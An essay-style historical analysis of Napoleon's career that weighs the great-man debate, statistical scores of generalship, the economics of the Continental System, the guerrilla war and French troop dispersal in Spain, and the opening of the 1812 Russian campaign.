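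Masséna's and Moreau's victories give Plekhanov some support, but two of his candidates, Joubert and Macdonald, had just lost battles in Italy, which Napoleon had conquered. Plekhanov allows that a different general might have been more peaceful, might not have roused all Europe against him, and might have died in the Tuileries palace in Paris instead of on St Helena. He treats this as a detail because the middle class would have ended up in power either way. But it is central to why Napoleon rose so far and fell, and Plekhanov's answer is that it depended on who the general was.

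In *The Hero in History* (1943), the American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked Engels and Plekhanov on this point. He recalled that William James had teased Herbert Spencer by asking whether another mother in Stratford-on-Avon would have delivered a duplicate Shakespeare if the first had died in infancy. Hook said that Engels in effect answered yes, and objected that a society may badly need a great man and still not get one.

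Hook also separates two kinds of influence. According to The Spectator's 1945 review of the book, an "eventful" man changes history because of his position and may have no special gifts, while an "event-making" man changes it through his own outstanding qualities. Napoleon was probably both, at different moments. A mediocre emperor could also have ordered half a million men into Russia, but few men in Napoleon's place could have won at Austerlitz.

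### Scoring Napoleon like a baseball player

Wellington remarked that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 men, a loose estimate, but one that measures a commander in the same units as his troops. Taken literally, this would have given Napoleon the equivalent of 113,000 men against 85,000 at Austerlitz and 200,000 against 280,000 at Leipzig, where he would still have been badly outnumbered.

In *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, Ethan Arsht (2017) tried to measure how much individual generals contributed to victory. He borrowed a baseball statistic, "wins above replacement", which estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with an easily available substitute. Arsht collected 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. He used the number of troops on each side to estimate how likely an average general would have been to win. A general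 who wins gets one minus that probability, and a general who loses has the probability deducted. For example, winning with an even chance earns half a point, while winning with a 90 per cent chance earns a tenth. Each general's score is the total over all his battles.

Napoleon came first with a score of about 16.7, and Julius Caesar was second with about 7.4. Arsht's data cover 43 of Napoleon's battles, of which he won 38. Subtracting his score from his wins implies that an average general with the same numbers of men would have won about 21 of the 43.

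The total tends to be higher for generals who fought often, and most of the generals in the data fought only one or two battles. Napoleon averaged about 0.39 points a battle, while a general who won every battle at even odds would average 0.5. Alexander the Great won all nine battles that Arsht listed for him, but nine wins at even odds are worth only 4.5 points.

The data are also poor. Wikipedia's troop numbers for ancient and medieval battles are often guesses, and its coverage is best for European wars. Even Napoleon's record varies by source; Chandler counted 34 major battles and six defeats. Wikipedia covers Jena and Auerstedt in one article, so a program that collects results from it could easily credit Napoleon with Davout's victory at Auerstedt.

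A more basic fault is that the model takes the number of men on the battlefield as given, although getting more men there was a large part of Napoleon's skill. Encircling Mack at Ulm with about three times Mack's strength would add very little to his score. A general who blundered into the same Austrians with half his army and scraped through would score better. Napoleon's score also includes advantages he did not create. The model adjusts for the number of soldiers but not their quality, so whatever the corps system and the Revolution's officers contributed counts towards his score.

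The score also counts battles one by one, regardless of what they were fought for. Borodino adds about half a point to Napoleon's total, as any victory between roughly equal armies would, even though the campaign destroyed his army. His victories of February 1814 also raise his total, though they came only weeks before he lost his throne. The score is some evidence that he was very good at winning battles. It can't explain his fall, because he kept winning battles for much of 1812 and 1814 while he was losing the war.

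### How much luck could explain

A long run of victories does not prove skill if enough generals are fighting. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury retell a conversation from the Manhattan Project in which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves what made a general great. Groves said that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three in every hundred had done so. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, the chance of five straight wins would be 1 in 32, or about three in a hundred.

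The table applies the same arithmetic to Napoleon. It gives the probability that a general with a fixed chance of winning each battle would do at least as well as Napoleon by luck alone. For Chandler's count, it treats every battle Napoleon did not lose as a win.

| Chance of winning each battle | At least 38 wins in 43 (Arsht's data) | At least 28 wins in 34 (Chandler's count) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
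| 60% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 70% | 1 in 240 | 1 in 13 |
| 80% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |

Pure luck at even odds is not a serious explanation for Napoleon's record. If all 6,619 of Arsht's generals had each fought 43 battles decided by coin toss, the chance that any of them would match Napoleon would be less than one in a thousand. But a general who could expect to win seven battles in ten, because he had better troops or weaker enemies, would need only moderate luck to match Chandler's count.

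Simkin and Roychowdhury found something similar when they studied German fighter pilots of the First World War. As a group, the pilots were credited with 6,759 victories against 810 defeats, so on average they lost only about one recorded fight in nine. At that rate, there was a 29 per cent chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would reach Manfred von Richthofen's 80 victories, a total that would look impossible if each fight were a coin toss. When they estimated how much skill varied between pilots, they found that Richthofen was most likely in the top 27 per cent.

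The comparison suggests judging Napoleon against other French generals of his day rather than against a coin toss. Those generals did not win seven battles in ten everywhere, as their defeats in Italy in 1799 show, so the better odds in the table probably came partly from Napoleon himself.

The calculation also assumes that battles are independent, but they are not. A victory raises the winning army's confidence and deprives the loser of guns and veterans, so winning streaks are more likely than the table implies. A general can decline battle when the odds look bad, and knowing when to decline is itself a skill. Luck also affects who gets to command in 43 battles. Tolstoy says that "millions of chances" gave Napoleon power, and describes him losing his nerve in front of the legislature during the coup of 1799 and succeeding only because his opponents were even more bewildered.

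### Studies of what happens when leaders change

Tolstoy's claim that leaders no more cause events than a watch rings the church bells can be tested by removing the leader and seeing whether events change. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken did something close to this by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in a country's economic growth afterwards is unlikely to have caused the change of leader. Growth shifted after these deaths more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats, and they found little sign of it in democracies.

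In *Hit or Miss?* (2009) the same two economists came close to testing Plekhanov's hypothetical, in which a bullet kills Napoleon at Arcole. They collected about 250 serious attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875, roughly a quarter of which succeeded, and compared countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived. Once someone has fired a shot or set off a bomb, whether it kills is largely luck. Countries whose autocrat died were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than countries whose autocrat lived. Engels may be right that a replacement always turns up, but in these cases the replacement often did not govern in the same way.

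In *History's Masters*, first circulated in 2020, Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century, who are closer to Napoleon's world. They took their measure of ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American who in the early twentieth century graded monarchs' intellect from biographies. A biographer may call a king clever because his reign went well, which is the mistake Tolstoy complained of, so they used inbreeding to predict ability. Royal families had intermarried for centuries, and the children of close relatives tended to be less able, whatever state their kingdom was in when they inherited it. The differences in ability that inbreeding predicted still had a sizeable effect on how well states did, including whether they gained or lost territory, a measure that does not depend on Woods's opinion.

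The effect disappeared where parliaments constrained the monarch. As emperor, Napoleon had a legislature that rarely resisted him, so he belongs with the rulers whose personal qualities mattered most. These studies measure the effect of rulers, not generals, so they aren't evidence about coup d'oeil on a battlefield. They do give reason to expect that Napoleon's judgment mattered a great deal in decisions only a ruler makes, such as which countries to fight and when to make peace.

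## The Continental System: economic war on Britain

Napoleon imposed the Continental System as a ruler rather than as a general. From November 1806 he tried to defeat Britain by keeping its goods out of Europe, largely because he had no other way to attack it. After Trafalgar his navy could neither escort an army across the Channel nor blockade British harbours, but he could control or intimidate most of the governments whose subjects bought British goods.

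Britain paid other countries to fight France, about £66 million in subsidies from 1793 to 1815, and Napoleon planned to cut off the source of that money. If every port on the Continent turned British goods away, British merchants would earn less abroad. Britain would then have to pay for its imports, troops overseas and subsidies in gold. As the gold ran out, the credit of the government and the Bank of England would collapse, and unemployed workers might riot. Without subsidies the coalitions would end, and Britain would have to make peace.

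Most of this economic warfare was old policy. Revolutionary France had banned British manufactures in 1793, and Britain had blockaded the French coast. O'Rourke (2005), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, follows Heckscher's *The Continental System* (1918) in arguing that each government mainly wanted to stop the other from earning precious metal through exports, and cared much less about depriving it of food or materials. Napoleon's innovation was to extend the ban to nearly the whole Continent.

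### The decrees

Napoleon issued the Berlin Decree on 21 November 1806, five weeks after Jena. It declared the British Isles under blockade, banned all trade in British goods, and closed ports to ships coming directly from Britain or its colonies. He applied it in Spain, Naples and Holland as well as in France. Russia and Prussia joined after Tilsit, and Denmark after the British bombarded Copenhagen in September 1807, but Sweden held out until 1810.

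Britain replied with Orders in Council, decrees the government can issue without an act of Parliament. The first, in January 1807, forbade neutral ships to trade between ports under French control. Those of November 1807 in effect made a neutral ship call at a British port before it could carry most goods to France or its allies. The British were willing to let the Continent have sugar and coffee if the trade passed through Britain.

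In the Milan Decree of 17 December 1807, Napoleon authorized the seizure of any ship that had called at a British port or let a British warship search it. A neutral captain bound for the Continent now risked capture by one side or the other whatever he did. The United States, the most important neutral, responded that month by forbidding its ships to sail to foreign ports, and kept the embargo in place for 14 months.

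### Smugglers, officials and allies

Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2015) traces the trade through ship movements reported in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. Direct sailings between Britain and the French Empire almost stopped. British merchants built up stocks at four places beyond Napoleon's reach: Gothenburg in Sweden, Gibraltar, Malta, and Heligoland, a tiny island off the German coast. From Heligoland, fishing boats landed goods on the German shore at night. Other goods came up the Danube from Trieste or over the Pyrenees. British exports to northern Europe fell to about a third of their peak, while those to the Mediterranean quadrupled. By 1812 the southern trade was five times as large as the northern.

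In the north, the ban's success depended on how many soldiers Napoleon could spare to watch the coast. Smuggling through Heligoland flourished in 1809, when he was fighting Austria, and declined once he had made peace and could send troops back. François Crouzet, the leading historian of the blockade's effect on Britain, thought it worked only twice, for about a year from mid-1807 and again from spring 1810 to the winter of 1812.

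Many of the people who had to enforce the ban profited by breaking it. Heckscher concluded that the ban's main result was to move customs revenue from the French state to smugglers and corrupt officials. Bourrienne, Napoleon's envoy in Hamburg, later claimed in his unreliable memoirs that he had imported English cloth to make coats for the French army.

Allied governments had little reason to be stricter, since the ban hurt their merchants and brought little in return. Econlib's *French Policy of Interests*, a chapter of Heckscher's book, describes how Napoleon used the system to sell French goods. He wanted to make the Kingdom of Italy an economic dependency, and after beating Austria he complained that his officials had missed the chance to fill Vienna's warehouses with French products. Allies were therefore giving up cheap British cloth partly to benefit French manufacturers.

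Napoleon evaded his own system too. In April 1808 he advised his brother Louis, King of Holland, to let English smugglers fetch Dutch gin, provided they paid in money and never in goods. From 1809 he sold licences for trade that his decrees forbade. In August 1810 the Trianon tariff in effect legalised many colonial imports at very high duties, so that the treasury would collect what smugglers had been charging. Two months later he ordered his officials to burn British manufactures wherever they found them. Britain also traded by licence and issued about 18,000 licences in 1810.

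The most striking exception was grain. In 1809 and 1810, when British harvests were poor and French ones abundant, Napoleon authorised food exports to Britain. This followed from the theory, since Britain would have to pay in gold. He also wanted to help French farmers, who were hurt by low prices, and he needed the revenue. O'Rourke wonders what would have happened if Napoleon had tried to starve Britain instead. Britain grew most of its own grain, so withholding French supplies would probably have raised prices and caused unrest, but not a famine. Even so, high bread prices were more likely to cause riots than a loss of bullion was.

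### New markets, gold and credit

British merchants also found customers outside Europe. When French troops marched on Lisbon in November 1807, the Portuguese royal family fled to Brazil and opened its ports to foreign trade two months later. After Napoleon deposed the Spanish king in 1808, Britain gained direct access to much of Spanish America. O'Rourke reports that Latin America's share of British manufactured exports rose from 3.3 per cent in 1804–1806 to 6.3 per cent in 1814–1816. The new markets could not absorb everything they were shipped. In one of Heckscher's stories, a cargo of ice skates reached Buenos Aires in December, which is summer there.

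The financial part of the plan worked a little better than the outcome suggests. A parliamentary committee found in 1810 that gold cost about 15 per cent more in paper pounds than its official price, and Wellington was often short of coin to pay his army. But the Bank of England had stopped redeeming its notes in gold in 1797, so a loss of gold could no longer force it to close. Parliament taxed incomes, and the government could borrow. O'Rourke objects that the theory assumed Britain needed a trade surplus to pay for war on the Continent, when capital from abroad could also pay for it. In the last three years of the war, Britain paid larger subsidies to its allies than ever.

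### What the blockade did to trade and prices

Trade statistics for these years are poor because customs houses did not record smuggled goods, so O'Rourke relies mainly on prices. An effective blockade should raise the price of a country's imports relative to its exports. He estimated the trend in each price series and measured how far the years 1807 to 1814 departed from it. He then converted the price changes into losses of economic welfare, using a simple model in which a country exchanges exports for imports and consumers can partly switch to home products. In this model, the loss is larger the more a country trades and the more its import prices rise.

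| O'Rourke's estimates for 1807–1814 | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of exports | −4% | +4% |
| Volume of imports | +2% | −52% |
| Price of sugar relative to textiles | +37% | +126% |
| Price of all imports relative to exports | +12% | +61% |
| Loss of economic welfare per year | 1.7–1.8% | 2.6–3.8% |

The changes in British trade volumes and in French exports are too small to distinguish from zero, but prices show that the blockade had an effect despite smuggling. Wheat in Britain cost about 41 per cent more relative to textiles than it would have in peacetime. Shipping a quarter of wheat (about 290 litres) from the Baltic cost 30 to 50 shillings in 1810, compared with 4s 6d in 1837. Napoleon could make trade within Europe expensive, but the British navy could make sugar, coffee and raw cotton expensive for the whole Continent, and he had no way of doing the same to Britain.

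The estimates combine the effects of both sides' measures and, after 1812, of Britain's war with the United States, so they don't show how much of France's loss Napoleon's own measures caused. By these estimates, France lost about twice as large a share of its welfare as Britain did, although the economic war was meant to exhaust Britain first.

### The slump of 1810 to 1812

Britain had an economic crisis during these eight years, which an average over the whole period can obscure. Its exports fell by about a third, from roughly £48 million in 1810 to £33 million in 1811. Banks and merchants failed, and cotton mills cut their hours. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north, broke machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. Wheat reached its highest yearly price of the war in 1812. Manufacturers petitioned against the Orders in Council, which had helped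 to close the American market, and the government withdrew them in June 1812. The United States had declared war a few days earlier, without knowing that the Orders would be withdrawn.

The slump is the best evidence that the system might have worked. It came during Crouzet's second period of effective enforcement, and cotton was especially exposed. By his estimates, Britain exported more than half of its cotton output, and 86 per cent of its yarn exports went to Europe. If Napoleon had kept the ports shut for several more years, while harvests stayed bad and America stayed closed, a British government might have had to negotiate.

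But he controlled only one of those conditions. British merchants had also sent far too many goods to South America and could not collect their debts, and the American ban on British goods in 1811 closed another large market. France had its own wave of bankruptcies in 1810 and 1811, so it was not obvious which country would give in first. The British government kept paying for Wellington's army even at the bottom of the slump, and exports partly recovered in 1812. The crisis suggests that the blockade could hurt Britain badly when other things went wrong at the same time, but not that it could have forced a surrender by itself.

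### An unplanned effect on French cotton

Juhász used the same disruption to study an effect Napoleon had not been aiming at. She asked whether French cotton spinning grew faster where protection from British competition rose most. Before the blockade, France was far behind Britain in spinning cotton by machine, and French machine-spun yarn in Paris cost at least twice as much as British yarn in London. During the blockade, smuggled goods came mostly from the south and east, so British yarn became much harder to get in northern France than in the south.

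For each department, the French unit of local government, she calculated the cheapest route to London before and during the wars. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land, and during the wars goods could pass only through the four smuggling centres. The average effective distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 with the equation

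S = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(D) + error,

where S is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants and D is the effective distance. The department effect removes any fixed local advantage, such as a fast river, and the year effect removes any change common to the whole Empire.

Her main estimate of γ was 33.11, which means that doubling the effective distance added about 23 spindles per thousand people. The predicted difference in capacity between departments at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the increase in distance was about equal to the average department's capacity in 1812. Across the Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which competed less with British imports, showed no similar effect, so general prosperity in the north is an unlikely explanation.

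Napoleon restricted imports of cotton yarn in 1806, and French spinners had asked for protection, so AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) goes too far in describing the blockade as unrelated to the textile trade. But nobody had planned to move the industry north. Napoleon distrusted cotton because the raw material came by sea. He taxed it heavily in 1810 and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

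The benefit to France is less certain than the shift between regions. In the 2018 published version, Juhász found that the favoured regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that French cotton was still strikingly backward around 1860 and that protection continued after 1815. The growth of French cotton spinning also did nothing to stop British subsidies. Juhász's study shows that the blockade was strong enough to change what people built and where, which is hard to reconcile with Heckscher's picture of a ban that nobody could enforce.

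### From customs posts to invasions

A gap anywhere along the coast weakened the ban everywhere else, so Napoleon kept extending the area he controlled. Portugal, an old British ally, would not fully comply in 1807, so he sent an army through Spain to occupy it. With his troops already in Spain, he replaced its king with his brother Joseph in 1808, and the war that followed let more British goods through. According to the 2014 version of Juhász's study, the Iberian Peninsula handled 60 per cent of all shipping between Britain and Europe for two years. Closing Portugal's ports did not require a new king in Madrid, so the blockade explains the presence of French troops in Spain better than Napoleon's decision to replace its king.

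In 1810 Napoleon annexed Holland because Louis had enforced the ban too loosely for him. That December he annexed the German North Sea coast, including the Duchy of Oldenburg, whose ruling family was related by marriage to Tsar Alexander.

When Russia joined the system, it lost its best customer, Britain, which had bought much of its timber, hemp and grain. The paper rouble was also falling. On 31 December 1810 Alexander issued a tariff decree that admitted neutral ships, many of which carried British goods, and put heavy duties on luxuries arriving by land, mostly French wine and silk. Russia never formally left the blockade before the war, but it had stopped enforcing it seriously. Napoleon and Alexander were also quarrelling over Poland, so the decree was only one cause of the invasion of 1812. The invasion took away troops Napoleon needed to guard the coasts.

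### Friction, theory or sea power

Little of this failure was friction in Clausewitz's sense, because smuggling was a response to the ban rather than an accident like a lost order or a flooded road. Stricter enforcement raised prices in France, so smugglers and customs officers could earn more by breaking the ban. More honest subordinates would have helped, which gives the human-limits reading some support, but they could not have closed Malta or Brazil to British trade.

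The mistaken theory did more damage. It led him to allow grain exports to Britain in a bad year, and to expect a loss of gold to defeat Britain when only a long loss of trade might have done so. Still, a better economist in his place would have faced the same British control of the sea, which O'Rourke convincingly identifies as the main reason Britain's losses were lighter. With command of the sea, Napoleon could have cut Britain off from America and Asia as well as Europe, though he could then also have invaded. He kept building warships after Trafalgar, but British squadrons watched his ports and his crews had little chance to train at sea.

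Of the four causes of defeat, inferior resources was therefore the main reason the blockade failed, and skill on land could not make up for them. The harm the blockade did to Napoleon came from his aims. He could have tolerated Russian evasion, as he tolerated his own licensed trade, and kept Russia as an imperfect ally. He had several years of evidence that people were evading the ban, and he responded by taking control of more coastline and making more enemies.

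## Occupation and resistance in Spain, 1808 to 1814

The French army that replaced Spain's king had entered the country as an ally. In October 1807 Spain agreed to let French troops cross its territory to attack Portugal, which had not fully closed its ports to Britain. By the spring of 1808, nearly 120,000 French soldiers were in Spain and had taken important fortresses by trickery, according to HistoryNet. *Conqueror and Administrator* (Rollet, 2008) reports that many Spaniards still welcomed them because they hoped the French would remove Manuel de Godoy, the hated chief minister of Charles IV. In March supporters of Charles's son Ferdinand stormed the royal residence at Aranjuez, and Charles abdicated in Ferdinand's favour.

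Napoleon could have recognised Ferdinand and kept a weak but obedient ally. Instead he brought Ferdinand and his father, Charles, to Bayonne, just inside France, and made Ferdinand return the crown to Charles and Charles give it up to Napoleon. In June he passed it to his brother Joseph. Rollet says Napoleon expected the Spanish court to go over to Britain sooner or later and thought little of the Spanish people.

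Madrid had already risen on 2 May. In *Napoleon's Cursed War*, a history of the popular resistance, Ronald Fraser counts 413 deaths that day and in the executions that followed. Mark Lawrence, who reviewed the book for Reviews in History, thinks it was closer to a mass panic than a rising. He and Fraser agree that the provincial risings that came next targeted the existing Spanish authorities, and that none broke out where French troops were in control.

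They also agree that the loss of Ferdinand made the collapse of government unusually severe, because the whole state had depended on the king. After Austerlitz and Friedland, Napoleon could make peace with a monarch whose subjects would then stop fighting, but in Spain he had removed the only person who could have ordered a general surrender. Provincial committees called juntas took over, and each could keep fighting after the French had defeated its neighbour.

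### Why beating Spain's armies did not end the war

In July 1808 a Spanish army trapped General Dupont's force at Bailén, in Andalusia, and took about 17,000 prisoners. Joseph fled Madrid. In November Napoleon came to Spain himself with much of the Grande Armée. He scattered the Spanish armies within weeks, entered Madrid in early December and pursued a British army, which later escaped by sea from Corunna. In January 1809 he left for Paris because Austria was arming, and he did not return to Spain.

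Napoleon's generals kept winning battles. Suchet beat General Blake twice in Aragon in June 1809, and in November the French destroyed the last large Spanish army at Ocaña. A French officer quoted by Rollet admitted that he and his comrades had thought taking Madrid would complete Spain's submission. But many of Blake's beaten soldiers formed small bands under their old officers, and peasants, priests and smugglers joined them. A typical band had about 50 men, who could break off a fight and disappear among the villagers. Suchet soon considered the bands more dangerous than the army he had defeated.

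### Where the French troops went

An army holding hostile country needs escorts for its couriers and convoys, and garrisons for the towns where it keeps its stores. Detachments large enough to avoid capture leave few men to fight battles. Wellington's army in Portugal made the problem much worse. The French had to spread out to hold the provinces, which let him attack one of their armies before the others arrived. When they gathered to fight him, the guerrilla bands and juntas recovered the provinces they had left.

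Oman, in *A history of the Peninsular War, Vol. 3, Sep. 1809-Dec. 1810*, gives the distribution of the French army in early 1810, before most of that year's reinforcements had joined it:

| Commander and area | Men |
|---|---|
| Soult, Andalusia | 73,000 |
| Augereau, Catalonia | 56,900 |
| Ney, around Salamanca, facing Portugal | 38,000 |
| Suchet, Aragon | 26,000 |
| Garrisons of the northern provinces | nearly 20,000 |
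| Reynier, around Talavera, facing Portugal | 18,000 |
| Joseph, Madrid and New Castile | 14,000 |

These figures add up to slightly more than Oman's total of 237,000, and they include about 16,000 sick and 44,000 men detached from their units. Only Ney and Reynier, with less than a quarter of the army, were facing Wellington.

Napoleon then sent about 138,000 more men, and by September 1810 there were 353,000 in Spain. Many of the new troops also held ground. He kept 15,000 men of the Young Guard near the Pyrenees and had 4,000 picked gendarmes police the road between Bayonne and Madrid. Marshal Masséna, whom he chose to conquer Portugal, had about 130,000 men in May, of whom some 86,000 were fit and free for active operations. Masséna invaded that September with about 65,000, according to Weapons and Warfare. The French in the Peninsula outnumbered Wellington's British and Portuguese regulars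 by about six to one, but fewer than one in five of them took part in the invasion meant to drive him out.

Catalonia shows how the bands used up an army. Marshal Macdonald, who replaced Augereau there, had agreed to protect Suchet during the siege of Tortosa. Small parties often disappeared between Tárrega and Cervera, two towns 12 miles apart in the middle of Macdonald's own quarters. In September 1810 the Spanish general Henry O'Donnell marched 6,000 regulars past the French garrisons in the north and captured a brigade of more than 1,200 men. Macdonald learned of it over a fortnight later, by way of France. In November he had to leave Suchet and take his corps north to bring a food convoy to Barcelona. Suchet had brought his army up to Tortosa in August, but irregulars kept attacking the boats that carried his guns and stores down the Ebro, and the siege did not start until December.

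Dispersal hurt the French in 1812. They had about 230,000 men in Spain that June, but Marshal Marmont had only about 50,000 with him when Wellington beat him at Salamanca in July. Soult and Joseph then joined forces and drove Wellington back to Portugal, but Soult had to abandon Andalusia to do it, and the French never recovered it. At Vitoria in June 1813, Joseph fought with roughly 60,000 men while General Clausel was hunting guerrillas in Navarre with a large force.

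Estimates of the total French loss are rough. *Peninsular War* (2018), a reposted encyclopaedia article, gives 180,000 to 240,000 dead, including 91,000 killed in the fighting. If so, between half and three fifths of the dead died of other causes, mainly disease. Over six years, that is 30,000 to 40,000 deaths a year, which is plausible given Oman's estimate that the French lost at least 25,000 men between the autumn of 1809 and September 1810, when they were mostly winning. On St Helena Napoleon called the war an ulcer, and historians still write of the "Spanish ulcer", a name that suits the war's steady losses.

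### The Lines of Torres Vedras

Wellington had a year to prepare for Masséna. In October 1809 he told his engineers to plan two successive lines of trenches and redoubts north of Lisbon, from the Atlantic to the estuary of the Tagus. These became the Lines of Torres Vedras. His plan also required people in the invaders' path to leave their homes and carry off or destroy food, carts, boats, mills and ovens. Portuguese militia and the Ordenança, a levy of armed peasants, were to surround the French, cut their road to Spain and keep their foragers from going far.

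Oman argues that none of these measures would have been enough without the others. The Lines could stop an army, but only hunger would make it leave, and it would go hungry only if it could neither find food nearby nor bring it from Spain. Wellington relied on an old saying that beyond the Pyrenees "large armies starve and small armies get beaten". The Portuguese had already used the same method against a Spanish invasion in 1762.

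Masséna reached the Lines in October 1810, saw that he could not break through and stayed in front of them for a month. In mid-November he withdrew to Santarém, where there was more food, and in March 1811 he retreated towards Spain. By Oman's reckoning he lost a third of his army. Despite the scheme, many peasants buried their grain instead of burning it, and the French held out for months on what they dug up. Wellington could feed his troops by sea through Lisbon, which the French navy could not prevent, but some of the refugees starved.

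### Guerrillas, bandits and regulars

Historians still argue over who the guerrillas were and how much they achieved. In Navarre, according to UNC Press' *The Fatal Knot*, a summary of John Tone's book, they were landowning peasants who fought to protect the old order. Charles Esdaile concluded instead that poverty, hunger, despair and the authorities drove men to fight, as quoted by Jordan (2006) in *Popular Resistance in the French Wars*, a review of a volume Esdaile edited. Esdaile and Leonor Hernández Enviz traced the occupations of 322 guerrillas and found that 63 per cent were people of some standing, such as clergy, officers, students, landowners and wealthy tenant farmers. Fraser, using a database of 751, found that small farmers were the largest single group. The disagreement may be partly about labels, since a peasant who owned good land in Navarre could count as a farmer in one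 study and a landowner in the other.

Many guerrilla bands robbed Spaniards too. Lawrence mentions Catalan villages that guerrillas and French raiding parties pillaged equally. But a bandit who robbed a French courier did the French as much damage as a patriot would have, so the guerrillas' motives do not determine their military value.

Esdaile's more serious charge, in a passage quoted in Theatrum Belli's *la guerilla espagnole dans la guerre contre les armees napoleoniennes*, is that the guerrillas probably did the allies more harm than good between late 1808 and early 1812. He argues that by weakening the regular Spanish army, they hastened the day when the French could turn overwhelming force on everyone else. Fraser replies that Wellington stayed out of the Spanish interior from December 1809 to May 1812, that Spain had no effective army of its own for most of that time, and that without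 the guerrillas people might have come to accept French rule. He adds that the guerrillas competed with French soldiers for food, which left the soldiers hungrier and sicker.

Suchet thought irregular war defended Spain better than its regular armies did, and many French officers blamed their defeat above all on the guerrillas. They had some reason to prefer that explanation, because losing to guerrillas they could not find was less embarrassing than losing to Wellington. The distribution of French troops in 1810 is better evidence of the guerrillas' effect than these opinions, but the guerrillas were not the only reason for it. Soult's men in Andalusia were also blockading Cádiz, and O'Donnell was commanding regular troops when he raided Catalonia.

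A revolt against the French broke out in Calabria, in southern Italy, in 1806. A British force landed, won a battle at Maida and returned to Sicily. With no allied field army left on the mainland, the French could disperse as widely as they liked to hunt down the rebels, and by 1810 they had brutally suppressed the revolt. In Spain, Wellington's army prevented the French from dispersing so freely. Wellington in turn needed the Spaniards, because he doubted that the Lines of Torres Vedras would hold against the much larger offensive that the French could have launched after conquering all of Spain.

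### Suchet in Aragon

The French did better in Aragon than almost anywhere else in Spain. In February 1810 Napoleon told Suchet, its new governor, that France would send him no more money. Suchet estimated he needed eight million francs to pay his troops, while the province had yielded only four million before the war. He decided he would get more from a working economy than from plunder.

Suchet paid his soldiers regularly and dismissed officers who looted. He reserved civil office for Aragonese, which the Spanish kings had not done, and they ran the courts, the police and tax collection. He refused to send the silver of Saragossa's most revered church to Madrid. The bishop agreed to prevent anti-French preaching, and in return Suchet protected the clergy and their incomes. He was also ruthless. His mobile columns shot captured guerrillas, and he took hostages and imprisoned hostile priests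 in France.

Much of this comes from Suchet's own memoirs, though the British veteran and historian Napier also praised how Suchet governed. Suchet's claims were fairly modest. He told his superiors that he had divided the people enough to start getting information, but had not won them all over.

Even this success depended on his being there with his troops. The bands he drove out re-formed in Navarre and Valencia, which other men governed, and came back. Napoleon also kept ordering him to conquer the neighbouring provinces. When he marched on Tortosa in 1810, the guerrilla leader Villacampa attacked the garrisons behind him so often that he had to send men back. In 1812, after he had moved on to Valencia, the guerrillas of Aragon were again among the most active in Spain.

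A decree of February 1810 removed Aragon from Joseph's control and let Suchet govern it independently. Napoleon gave other generals similar independence, and most of them used it to plunder their provinces. According to HistoryNet, Napoleon is supposed to have said that with two generals like Suchet he would already have finished the war in Spain, but winning might also have required leaving them in place.

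### Orders from Paris

Napoleon meant to return to Spain. In July 1809, six days after the armistice with Austria, he was choosing troops to send there, and in October he planned to lead 100,000 men there himself. He mentioned the journey in his letters until the middle of December, but not after that. Oman connects the change with Napoleon's divorce from Josephine and the negotiations for an Austrian bride, whom he married in April 1810.

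Napoleon appointed no commander-in-chief in his place. Masséna had no authority over troops outside his command and could ask for their help only through Paris. The northern provinces became separate military governments whose generals answered to Napoleon alone. Soult did much as he pleased in Andalusia and kept its revenue. Joseph had only about 800,000 francs a month, from the area around Madrid, while his government cost four million. Ney's men took the money from Joseph's provincial treasury at Ávila.

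Napoleon's orders took three weeks to a month to arrive, and they were often out of date by then. Oman says Napoleon sometimes admitted that he could not direct a war at that distance, then went back to trying. Oman thinks Napoleon feared giving any subordinate too much power. The results were still visible in 1812, when Soult repeatedly refused to help Joseph and Marmont in the months before Salamanca.

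Napoleon's presence would probably have made the most difference in 1810. Oman argues that every marshal would have had to follow a single plan, and Napoleon could have made Soult march on Lisbon from the south while the main army came from the north. But a larger army would have gone hungry sooner in a country stripped of food, so he would have needed stores and transport that Masséna never had. Still, he would have had a fair chance of forcing the British to leave by sea, and without Wellington to oppose them, the French might gradually have subdued Spain as they did Calabria.

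Pacifying Spain would have taken years, and Napoleon could not have stayed that long. He won a string of victories during his two months there in the winter of 1808–1809, but they did not bring peace. He left in 1809 because of the threat of war with Austria, and the campaigns in Russia and Germany would have drawn him away in 1812 and 1813. One man could not command in both places, which supports the view that human limits constrained him. But no other campaign kept him from returning in 1810, and only his own distrust prevented him from putting one marshal in charge of the others.

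## Supply, distance and disease in Russia in 1812

Napoleon's absence partly explains the failure in Spain, but he commanded the disastrous Russian campaign in person. He had more than a year to prepare and the largest army Europe had yet seen. According to Leggiere's *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* (2015), it had about 600,000 men and 1,300 guns, of which 93,000 men and 250 guns returned. More than half of the returning men were Austrians and Prussians.

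The Prussian and Austrian contingents can be roughly compared with the rest of the army. Together they numbered a little over 50,000 men, and neither went far into Russia, because Napoleon used them on the flanks, the Prussians near Riga and the Austrians in the south-west. Most of them came home, while fewer than one in ten of the other troops did. Distance explains only part of the difference, because both governments had joined the invasion unwillingly and their generals avoided hard fighting.

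Many of the missing men had deserted or been captured. *Paratyphoid Fever and Relapsing Fever in 1812 Napoleon's Devastated Army* (Barbieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of deaths as about 300,000.

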